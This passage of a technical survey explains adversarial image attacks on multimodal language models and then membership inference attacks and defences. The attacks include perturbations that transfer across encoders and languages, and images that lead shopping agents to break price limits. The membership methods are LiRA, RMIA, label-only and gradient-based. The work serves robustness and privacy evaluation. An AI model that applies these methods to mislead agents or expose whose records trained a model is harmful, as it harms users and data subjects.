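Targeted attacks do better with a much longer search. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open model that joins CLIP's vision encoder to the language model Vicuna. With 10,000 steps through the full model, they obtained the target caption nearly every time at a budget of only 4/255, or 0.016. They tested only 25 pictures with three target captions each, and LLaVA is not one of the four models above, but the result is a good reason to distrust a low success rate after 50 steps.

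Their untargeted tests used 500 pictures from each dataset. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human captions and gives rarer ones more weight. For VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, they measured accuracy.

| Attack on LLaVA | COCO caption score | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.3 | 75.5% |
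| 100 steps, one reference answer, 4/255 | 12.9 | 28.4% |
| 100 steps, one reference answer, 8/255 | 6.3 | 26.3% |
| Several reference answers, repeated on survivors, 8/255 | 1.6 | 0% |

Doubling the budget lowered the model's accuracy on VQAv2 by only two points, while the stronger attack reduced it to zero. A likely reason is that many questions have several acceptable answers, so an attack that makes "sofa" less probable may not stop the model from answering "couch".

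The weaker attack had also made one defence look better than it was. Earlier researchers had reported that changing the text prompt, for example by warning the model that the picture might have been tampered with, improved robustness. Malik and colleagues found that the gain nearly vanished under the stronger attack.

Replacing the encoder helped much more. With an encoder of the same size that had been adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned images, LLaVA scored 120.3 on unaltered COCO pictures and 53.1 under the strongest attack. Adversarially training LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder cut its average caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and left it scoring zero under attack.

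### One picture, many languages

If most of the damage happens in the vision encoder, it should not matter much which language the attacker used to compute the loss. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* on PALO and PARROT, two multilingual models built like LLaVA. They altered 500 pictures per dataset, using 100 steps at 8/255 and a loss computed against a reference caption in one language, then asked for captions in the other languages the model supports. PALO supports ten languages and PARROT supports six.

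Adversarial images computed using one language degraded captions in all the others. For example, an attack computed in Bengali also worked in English and French. When the researchers scored English captions with CIDEr, attacks computed in English did the most harm, followed by those in Chinese and other well-supported languages, then those in less-supported languages. The researchers attribute the transfer to a representation that the languages share. The shared encoder would explain much of it more simply, since every caption starts from the same corrupted embedding.

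A tester can therefore compute the attack in one language and reasonably estimate how vulnerable the model is in others. To estimate the worst case, it makes sense to start with the language the model handles best.

### When a language model is the judge

CIDEr compares wording, so it is awkward to use across languages. The multilingual study mainly had another model, GPT-4.1 Nano, score each caption from 1 to 10 against a human-written one. GPT-4.1 Nano was not given the image, so a caption could lose marks for correctly mentioning something the human had left out. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may also be stricter in some languages than in others, and they base their conclusions on broad trends instead of small differences.

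Zini and colleagues used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to decide whether two descriptions matched. They instructed it to count an untargeted attack as successful if the descriptions differed in main idea, object or action. By that rule, changing "a dog running on grass" to "a dog lying on grass" is a success, even though the attacked model still recognises the dog. They do not report how often Granite-4.0-micro was wrong.

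Judge errors matter most when the true success rate is low. If a judge errs on 5% of pairs in either direction, a true rate of 60% is measured as 59%, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%. Phi-3.5-Vision's entire targeted success rate could come from a judge that wrongly accepted 1.6% of failed attempts. Testers can estimate the error by labelling a few hundred pairs by hand. They can also give the judge two descriptions of the same unaltered picture and count how often it calls them different.

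The threshold for success also affects the result. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has the attacked model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then has GPT-4o rate how similar the descriptions are, counting any rating above 0.5 as a success. This success rate is not comparable with one from a yes-or-no judge, even at the same budget.

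A missing baseline can mislead readers even when no judge is needed. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered 100 chest X-rays from four diagnostic categories, and GPT-4.1 misclassified 61% of them. The case study doesn't report GPT-4.1's error rate on the unaltered X-rays. Random guessing among four equally common categories would be wrong 75% of the time, so some of the errors, perhaps many, may have nothing to do with the attack.

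### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack computed on one encoder works on another model only if it disturbs that model's encoder and the disturbance then survives the projector and language model to change the answer. Many earlier studies assumed that both models use the same encoder, which makes the second model's encoder easiest to disturb.

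*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies altered images that lead shopping agents to break their price limits, gives a rough measure of how much that assumption matters. The attack's success rate was 82% on the CLIP encoder used as the reference, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper rounds these figures and treats them as indicative only. Malik and colleagues likewise found that transfer depended on the vision encoder and was limited between models with different encoders, even if they shared a language model.

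Zhang and colleagues ran seven earlier attacks on a CLIP encoder with a perturbation limit of 8/255, then tested the resulting images on other models' captioning. Success rates ranged from 19% to 31% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 13% to 32% on InternVL3. Even on LLaVA, which uses a version of the same encoder, they ranged only from 18% to 46%.

To find out why, they compared the 20% of image patches that were most important to CLIP with the 20% that were most important to LLaVA when it wrote a caption. Of the patches in at least one set, 11.2% were in both, while two randomly chosen sets would average 11.1%. An attack that concentrates on the patches most important to the encoder may therefore miss those the full model uses.

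Their own attack uses a caption to find the relevant parts of the picture and concentrates the changes there. It succeeded on 39% of pictures with Qwen2.5-VL and 41% with InternVL3. But in their formula, 8/255 is the average limit per pixel. If the relevant region covered a fifth of the picture evenly, its pixels could change by up to 34/255. The earlier attacks limited every pixel to 8/255, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better choosing where to change the picture.

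Attacks computed on several encoders at once succeed much more often, as they do against image classifiers. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks computed on single models fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, and an attack on both models together fooled it 41% of the time. Adding two more models raised this only to 45%. Zhang and colleagues combined three CLIP encoders with random changes to the input, and the best of the earlier attacks then changed GPT-4o's captions 64% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 59% and GPT-5.4's 64%. Keeping the weights private is therefore not enough protection, and GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4o.

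Targeted transfer attacks can also fool recent commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Such examples prove the attack can work but don't measure how often it succeeds.

Attacks do not always transfer well between tasks or models. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested perturbations computed to disrupt image-text retrieval, which means matching pictures with captions. Every method transferred notably less well to writing captions and to locating a described object. The captioning test also changed the model and the dataset, so the change of task may not fully explain the drop there. Attacks can also transfer from one model to another but not in reverse, according to *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for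 Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026). A tester should therefore report the result for each pair of models separately.

### Ranking models without attacking them

Strong attacks on these models take a lot of computation, which makes the gradient-structure score of Wang and colleagues attractive. It needs one gradient per picture and no labels. For a vision-language model, the tester asks a question about a picture, takes the model's own answer as the reference, and computes the input gradient of the loss. The program then marks the strongest edges in the picture and in a map of the gradient's signs, and measures how well the two sets of edges coincide. One of its measures is

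$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where *A* and *B* are the two sets of edge pixels. If each has 100 pixels and they share 60, the score is 0.6. The idea is that a robust model's sensitivity follows the visible structure of the picture, while a fragile model's is scattered.

Wang and colleagues scored and ranked five versions of LLaVA, each with a different vision encoder, in under two minutes using ten pictures. The score ordered 76% of model pairs the same way as an attack did for pictures of faces, and 70% for pictures of places. Choosing the settings beforehand on image classifiers raised these figures to 83% and 77%.

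That is less impressive than it sounds. Five models make ten pairs, and four of those include the one model whose encoder had no adversarial training. A score that ranked this model last and the others at random would agree on 70% of pairs on average.

The attack used for comparison was also fairly weak. It left the undefended model with 57.6% accuracy on questions that all five models had originally answered correctly. At the same budget, the strongest attack by Malik and colleagues reduced the accuracy of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder to zero on the same kind of question. The four defended models were within six points of each other, so a stronger attack might well change their order.

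Wang and colleagues say their scores are comparable only among models that share a task and face the same type of attack. They also report that the method works less well on vision transformers, the design behind most of these encoders, because their gradients look patchy. The method repeatedly placed one CLIP-type model fifth of seven, although that model ranked first under the attack. They have no general proof linking the score to robustness and do not offer it as a replacement for attacks.

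## Running a membership inference attack on a classifier

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. The simplest attack uses only the target model. In stronger attacks, the attacker first trains other models, called reference models, on known data to find out how much training on a record changes a model's output for that record.

### Thresholding the loss

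*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) studies attacks that need no reference models. In the best-known version, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. The paper measures success by the membership advantage, the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR). Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

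The advantage grows with overfitting. In one crude attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. The TPR is then the model's accuracy on its training data and the FPR is its accuracy on new data, so the advantage is exactly the gap between them. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes. Their ordinary CIFAR-100 network classified 96.75% of training images and 69.30% of test images correctly, so this attack would have an advantage of 0.27. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 99.94% and 93.63%, which gives an advantage of 0.06.

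Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference to work. They showed how someone could tamper with a training algorithm so that the model generalises almost as well as before, but an attacker can tell from its outputs exactly which records it was trained on. Even without tampering, models that overfit equally can differ in vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues found that among CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, some were 100 times more vulnerable than others.

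One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure confidence. The CIFAR-10 network that Jebreel and Sánchez trained had a small accuracy gap, but its average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images. Across their models, this loss ratio was closely related to how well a strong attack worked. A developer can compute the ratio without running an attack, so it is a useful early warning.

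A loss threshold works well for identifying non-members but cannot confidently identify members. Carlini and colleagues found that, among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, predicting "member" was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Some images are so easy that any decent model has a low loss on them, whether or not it was trained on them.

### Reference models and an attack classifier

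Shokri and colleagues introduced reference models, which they called shadow models, in 2016. Their attack has five steps:

1. Collect or generate data similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several reference models of the same type as the target, each on a random part of that data.
3. Query each reference model with records from inside and outside its training set, and label its answers "member" or "non-member".
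4. Train an attack classifier to predict that label from a model's answer and the record's class.
5. Give the attack classifier the target's answer on the record in question.

The attacker can generate the data in step 1 by querying the target model, so the attack requires no prior knowledge of the training data. Shokri and colleagues used this attack on the Google and Amazon services and the hospital records described earlier.

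Its accuracy there was above 70%, but when Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 reference models, it identified only 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Yeom and colleagues had already found that an attack needing much less computation did almost as well as Shokri's on several of the same datasets. Shokri's attack classifier learns how members and non-members of a class usually differ, so it judges easy and hard pictures of a cat by the same standard.

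### LiRA: a separate test for each record

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to take account of how hard each record is. The attacker trains *N* reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in the training data of half the models. For every record and model, the attacker takes the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct class and converts it to log-odds:

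$$\phi(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the log-odds roughly follow a normal curve. The attacker fits one curve to the record's scores from the models trained on it and another to its scores from the rest. The last step is to query the target and compare the heights of the two curves at the score it gives:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

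A ratio of 20 means that the observed score is 20 times as likely if the record is a member as if it is not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can find more members at a given FPR than one that thresholds the true likelihood ratio. LiRA, however, only estimates that ratio, using one number per model and two fitted curves.

Two invented records show why the separate curves matter. All four curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the natural logarithm of the ratio is half the difference between the squared distances from the observed score to the two means. For record A, the logarithm is (2.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 3, so the ratio is *e*³, or about 20. For record B, the logarithm is (0.5² − 0.3²)/2 = 0.08, so the ratio is about 1.08.

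| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score from models trained on it | 4 | 6.2 |
| Mean score from models not trained on it | 2 | 6 |
| Score from the target | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Target's probability for the correct class | 0.989 | 0.9985 |
| Target's loss | 0.011 | 0.0015 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.08 |

Record A is more likely than record B to have been in the training set, because the target model's output on A would be unusual for a model that had never seen A. A single loss threshold for all records ranks them the other way, because the target's loss on B is lower. But B is easy for every model, and training on it hardly changes the score.

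On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the method adds. With a single loss threshold, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.0%. Giving every record its own threshold, midway between its two means, raised it to 1.7%. Switching from the loss to log-odds raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the model with a mirrored copy of each image raised it to 7.5%, and adding slightly shifted copies raised it to 8.4%. These extra queries helped because training had used such copies too.

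A careless implementation can lose much of this. When *p* is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − *p* to zero, the same saturation that kept FGSM from getting useful gradients. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes instead of subtracting *p* from 1 avoids the problem.

### What LiRA costs and what the attacker must know

Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for the CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours. The same models can be used to test every record in the dataset. Adding models beyond 64 brought diminishing returns. With fewer than 64, estimating one variance for all records worked better, because each record had too few scores to estimate its own variance.

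This version is called "online" because the attacker has to train models on the records being tested. The offline version uses only models that were not trained on the record, and estimates how often such a model would score as high as the target did. For record A, the target's score is 2.5 standard deviations above the non-member mean, and a model not trained on A would score that high 0.6% of the time. For record B, the score is half a standard deviation above the mean, which would happen 31% of the time.

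Published results for the offline version disagree. Carlini and colleagues measured a TPR of 7.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% online. Jebreel and Sánchez got 3.3% offline and 10.3% online on the same dataset. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, also found the offline attack much weaker than published, even though they ran the original code, so a tester can't assume that offline LiRA comes close to the full attack.

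The attacker does not need to copy the target's training exactly. LiRA worked just as well when the reference models and the target shared no training records, though it found fewer members when the reference data came from a different source. Using a similar network design instead of the same one made little difference. Correctly guessing how the target's developers had altered the training images mattered most.

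### Why a low false-positive rate became the standard

The table gives results from Carlini and colleagues, who ran all the attacks on the same models with up to 256 reference models. Accuracy is measured on an even mix of members and non-members, and the TPR is at an FPR of 0.1%. The third and fourth attacks come from earlier researchers who also adjusted for how hard each record is.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR, CIFAR-100 |
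|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy of the five on both datasets. It makes confident guesses only about unusual records and is close to chance on the rest. But it was the best of the earlier attacks at confidently identifying CIFAR-10 members. A developer who chose a test by its accuracy would have picked the loss threshold or Shokri's attack, and either would have made the model look almost perfectly private.

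Carlini and colleagues describe LiRA as ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, but the gain depends on the rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about four times as many members as the best earlier attack. At 0.001%, it found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members and 11.2% of CIFAR-100 members, while no earlier attack found more than 0.9% of either dataset's members.

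### RMIA: fewer reference models

Few testers can afford hundreds of models for a large network. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) to work with as few as one. It first compares the target's probability for the correct class with the average probability from the reference models:

$$r(x)=\frac{\Pr(x\mid\theta)}{\Pr(x)}$$

Here θ is the target model, and Pr(*x*) is the average. The attacker computes the same ratio for many other records *z* from the general population. The score of *x* is the share of them that it beats by a factor of at least γ, which is 1 or more:

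$$\text{Score}(x)=\Pr_z\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{r(z)}\ge\gamma\right)$$

The average should include models trained on *x*, but an offline attacker has none. Zarifzadeh and colleagues therefore adjust the average upwards to ½[(1 + *a*)Pr_out(*x*) + (1 − *a*)], where Pr_out is the average from models not trained on *x* and *a* is a constant that the attacker tunes. Suppose Pr_out is 0.88 for record A and *a* is 0.5. The adjusted average is 0.91, and the ratio is 0.989/0.91, or about 1.09. The same calculation gives a ratio of almost exactly 1 for record B. If five population records have ratios of 0.90, 0.97, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.12, and γ is 1, A's ratio is higher than four of them, so A scores 0.8. B's ratio is higher than two, so B scores 0.4.

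The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Reference models | RMIA, AUC | RMIA, TPR | LiRA, AUC | LiRA, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, offline | 0.686 | 1.2% | 0.532 | 0.5% |
| 4, offline | 0.710 | 2.9% | 0.546 | 1.0% |
| 127, offline | 0.717 | 4.2% | 0.552 | 1.4% |
| 254, online | 0.723 | 4.3% | 0.720 | 3.4% |

With one reference model, RMIA is close to its best AUC, but it needs more models to find many members at a low FPR. With 254 models, RMIA and LiRA perform almost equally well, though LiRA's AUC was slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (0.915 against 0.910).

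For a single target model, RMIA's comparison with population records cannot change the order in which the attack ranks records, because a record with a higher ratio always beats at least as many population records. Zarifzadeh and colleagues credit much of RMIA's strength to this comparison, but its better results with few models probably come from averaging probabilities, which is more stable than fitting curves to a handful of scores. The population records are useful for setting the threshold. With γ at 1, labeling as members only the records that beat at least 99% of the population gives an expected FPR of 1%, and the attacker can set this threshold without knowing any of the target's members.

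### InfoRMIA: removing the ties

RMIA's score can take only as many values as the number of population records allows. With five of them there are six possible scores, and many members and non-members will tie. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, replaced the count with an average of logarithms:

$$\text{Score}(x)=\ln r(x)-\sum_z p(z)\,\ln r(z)$$

The weights *p*(*z*) are the reference models' average probabilities for the population records, scaled to add up to 1. If the five records above have equal weights, A scores about 0.07 and B about −0.01. The score is continuous, and the attacker no longer has to choose γ. The sum is the same for every *x*, so for any single target model, InfoRMIA ranks records by their ratios.

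Tao and Shokri compared InfoRMIA and RMIA using four offline reference models. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 population records, both attacks had an AUC of 0.833. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, InfoRMIA identified 5.8% of members and RMIA identified none. On shopping records, InfoRMIA identified 0.3% and RMIA again identified none. InfoRMIA gave the same results with a tenth of the population records.

RMIA's zeros are suspicious because Zarifzadeh and colleagues had found 1.3% of CIFAR-10 members with RMIA at the stricter FPR of 0.01%. They used only 25 population records, though with 254 reference models. Part of the difference may therefore come from the settings of the later test. InfoRMIA still seems the better default of the two, because it removes a source of error with almost no extra computation.

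The choice between this family and LiRA depends on how many reference models the tester can train. With a few, RMIA and InfoRMIA are clearly stronger. Sources disagree about which attack is better with hundreds. Jebreel and Sánchez cite studies in which LiRA finds more members, while Tao and Shokri consider LiRA and RMIA about equal and say that some public versions of RMIA contain mistakes. A tester with that many models can use them for both attacks with little extra computation. It may also be possible to reduce the computation needed for training. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, train a small number of models to imitate the target, and report better results than existing attacks with less than 5% of the computation.

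### How many of the accused are members

Even a low FPR can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. The share of accused records that really are members is the precision, also called the positive predictive value (PPV). If a fraction π of the candidates are members, it is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

With the same attack and model, precision depends on the fraction of candidates that are members. For example, an attacker might test 100,000 candidates using an attack with a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%. If half are members, the attacker flags 1,000 members and 50 non-members, so the precision is 95%. If 1% are members, the attacker flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so the precision is 17%.

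The standard test uses an even mix of members and non-members, so it corresponds to the first case. Trying to find out which residents of a city were in a medical study is closer to the second. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR because neither depends on the share of members, which is often unknown. A reader can then use these rates to work out the precision for the situation that matters.

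Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA's precision under conditions they considered realistic. They trained the target with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied changes to the training images. On CIFAR-10, this cut LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet cut the TPR to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%.

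Second, they set the threshold using the reference models. Most evaluations set it using the target's own scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker would not have. With about 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives, so the tester picks a threshold that produces none, which makes the precision 100% whatever the share of members.

Thresholds from the reference models worked poorly on the better-trained targets. The intended FPR was 0.001%, but the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between targets. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. These averages overstate the attack's precision because they weight each target equally, regardless of how many false positives it produced. Putting the average TPR of 0.224% and the average FPR into the formula gives a precision of only about 6% when 1% of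 candidates are members.

### The most vulnerable record

A TPR of 4% could mean that every member has a 4% chance of exposure, or that 4% of members are always exposed and the rest are safe. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that a person whose record is in the data cares only about their own risk. They illustrate this with a "name and shame" defence that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. This output reveals with certainty whether that person is a member, but in an evaluation over 50,000 records the attacker's TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, and the defence looks even safer when more records are added.

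One experiment measured how unevenly models leak by training 20,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data and computing a separate TPR for every image. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was about 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most vulnerable images had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or showed something unusual, such as a ship on land.

Training 20,000 models for every evaluation is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries, which are records designed to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real record. They include each of 500 canaries in the training data of a random half of 64 models and attack only the canaries. This gives 16,000 tests on non-members, enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%. Using images with random wrong labels as canaries gave a result close to that for the most vulnerable image. Attacking the 500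 most vulnerable real images instead gave a TPR of only 63%, because vulnerability falls quickly after the first few.

### Five defences retested

Aerni and colleagues then examined five methods meant to protect training data, none of which has a mathematical guarantee. They tuned each method so that the trained model classified at least 88% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and adapted the attack and the canaries to each method. The TPR on canaries was from 2 to more than 50 times the TPR on ordinary images.

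One defence, HAMP, replaces the model's probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Standard LiRA found only 2.1% of ordinary members, because it relies on those probabilities. An attack that used only the predicted labels found nearly three times as many. Another defence first trains the network on images without their labels, so mislabelled images don't work as canaries. Aerni and colleagues instead used images from ImageNet as canaries and attacked the part of the network trained without labels. This raised the TPR to as much as 65%.

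A third defence, DFKD, trains the final model only on synthetic images, with labels from a model that saw the private data. Earlier researchers had argued that this protects privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the real ones. DFKD appeared to be the most private of the five defences over the whole dataset, but on mislabelled canaries the attack's TPR against it was 72.2%, the second worst result.

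SELENA's proof covers less than its users need. SELENA trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, and the final model learns each record's label from teachers that never saw that record. The proof shows that the teachers' answer on a record reveals nothing about whether that record was in the data, but the answer can still reveal whether a different record was. Suppose the data contain a cat picture wrongly labelled "truck" and a near-copy with the right label. Some teachers that never saw the near-copy did see the mislabelled picture, so they call the near-copy a truck and pass the mistake on to the final model.

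The attack on SELENA reached a TPR of 13.8% with mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% when each canary had a duplicate. The duplicate was in the training data only half the time, which limited the attack. When it was always included, the attack was almost perfect. SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

They also compared the defences with DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for training with differential privacy, which limits each record's effect on a training step and adds noise. Earlier evaluations had used versions of DP-SGD with no more than 80% accuracy, which made the alternatives look attractive. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise until accuracy reached 91%. This raised ε above 100 million, which made the formal guarantee meaningless, but defences of similar accuracy still had a TPR at least 5.5 times higher. At 88% accuracy,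 DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the most private of the five defences.

DP-SGD was not better in every respect. SELENA and DFKD reached 92% to 93% accuracy, while DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection when pushed to about 92%. All of these results come from one dataset. They are strong evidence against the five defences as tested, but weaker evidence about what would happen on other kinds of data.

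The defences' designers do not seem to have published a reply. Jebreel and Sánchez found some evidence to the contrary, since ordinary measures against overfitting greatly reduced LiRA's success without any special defence. They also question whether a fixed set of "vulnerable" records exists. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. At a target FPR of 0.001%, LiRA identified 4,833 images in at least one repetition, but only 367 in all 12. Ranking images by likelihood ratio was more stable, with two repetitions sharing on average 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images.

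Some people can still be at risk when the average is low. Even with the stronger measures against overfitting, 401 images met a strict standard in at least one of the 12 repetitions. The standard required LiRA to identify an image as training data for at least half of the 128 models trained on it and for none of the 128 models trained without it. No image met it in all 12. A developer therefore cannot protect people by running the attack once and deleting the records it finds, because retraining may expose different ones.

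## What gradients and adversarial inputs add to membership inference

LiRA and RMIA both need the probability that the model gives to the correct class, but many services return only a label. From a single label, an attacker can do little more than guess "member" whenever the model is right. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr, Carlini and Papernot, 2020) shows how to infer more from labels by searching for adversarial examples.

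### Distance to the boundary in place of a score

For a logistic classifier, an input's L2 distance from the decision boundary is proportional to the size of its logit, as in the DeepFool example, so ranking correctly classified inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking by confidence. Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but they are nearly linear close to the data. Since training makes a model more confident on members, members should tend to lie further from the boundary.

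The attack has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on similar data, and find the distance that best separates its members from non-members.
2. Query the target with the record. If the label is wrong, count the distance as zero.
3. If the label is right, use HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, to find the closest input that the target labels differently.
4. Predict "member" if the distance to that input is above the threshold from step 1.

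The attacker can replace step 3 with methods that need less computation. One is to add random noise to the record many times and count how often the model still labels it correctly. Another, for images, is to shift or rotate the image slightly and give the pattern of the model's right and wrong answers to a small attack classifier.

On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries per record were enough to match both an attack that used confidence scores and a white-box attack that measured distance with Carlini–Wagner. At one provider's prices, these queries cost about $0.25. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise method did better than HopSkipJump. The strongest attack combined boundary distance with shifted images and used about 12,500 queries.

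The table gives each attack's accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| "Member" if the label is right | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Confidence scores | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Shifted or rotated images | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance and shifted images | 89.2% | 58.7% |

These models overfit heavily, so the crude attack in the first row already achieves most of the improvement over guessing on CIFAR-100. The attacks also make many false accusations, which the averages don't show. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks found nearly all members, and an attack that does so with 88% accuracy must wrongly accuse about 24% of non-members. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) later found the existing label-only attacks ineffective at low false-positive rates, and *OSLO* (2024)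 describes the same weakness. *Chameleon*'s own remedy requires the attacker to plant records in the training data. Label-only attacks are therefore good evidence that hiding the scores does not make an overfitted model private, but the 2020 versions are poor at confidently identifying one person.

### Why blurring the scores does not help

MemGuard is a defence that changes a model's probabilities after training but never its predicted label. On Texas hospital records, it cut the accuracy of an attack on the confidence scores from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. The noise attack stayed at 80.3%, because it uses only labels.

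Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this confidence masking and compare it to gradient masking. MemGuard's designers had tuned their attacks on reference models without MemGuard, so the attacks relied on high scores that the defence had removed. The results show a warning sign similar to those for gradient masking. Guessing "member" whenever the model predicts the correct label was 73.9% accurate on the hospital records, and an attacker who has the scores can always ignore them and use this method instead. A defence that seems to push attacks below this baseline has probably beaten only the attack used in the test.

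A second defence, adversarial regularisation, trains the model to fool a classifier that infers membership from the model's scores. It kept the confidence attack within three percentage points of chance, but label-only attacks did much better because the defence had barely narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, which an attacker can detect from labels alone.

### What the weight gradient adds

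An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for any record. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) reasoned in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* that training repeatedly pushes this gradient towards zero on members. A network can have millions of weights, many more than the number of training records, so the gradients may differ between members and non-members even when the outputs are similar.

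They computed the gradient for each layer and trained an attack network to predict membership from these gradients. The attacker in these tests already knew half of the target's training records and used them to train the attack network. The table gives the attack network's accuracy.

| Target | Model's output only | Outputs of hidden layers | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
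| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Using the network's hidden layers added almost nothing to the attack, while using gradients added between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 54.5% instead of 67.7% for the output-only attack on DenseNet, which would make the gain from gradients on that model 20 points. The smaller gain is safer to cite.

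A logistic classifier shows why gradients don't always help. Its weight gradient is −(1 − *p*) times the input, or (−0.18, −0.06, −0.12, −0.09) in the four-feature example. Anyone with the record and the model's probability *p* can compute it without seeing the weights. Any advantage from white-box access has to come from hidden layers, or from comparing the record's gradient with those of other records.

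In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by exchanging weight updates, so the participants have white-box access by design. On DenseNet, a server that only observed each party's updates identified membership with 79.2% accuracy. A server that also cut one party off from the others' updates, and kept changing the weights to raise the loss on the target records, reached 87.3%. If a target record is in that party's data, the party's training quickly lowers the loss again.

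### Whether the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived a result that seems to rule out any white-box advantage. They assumed that training produces weights *w* with probability

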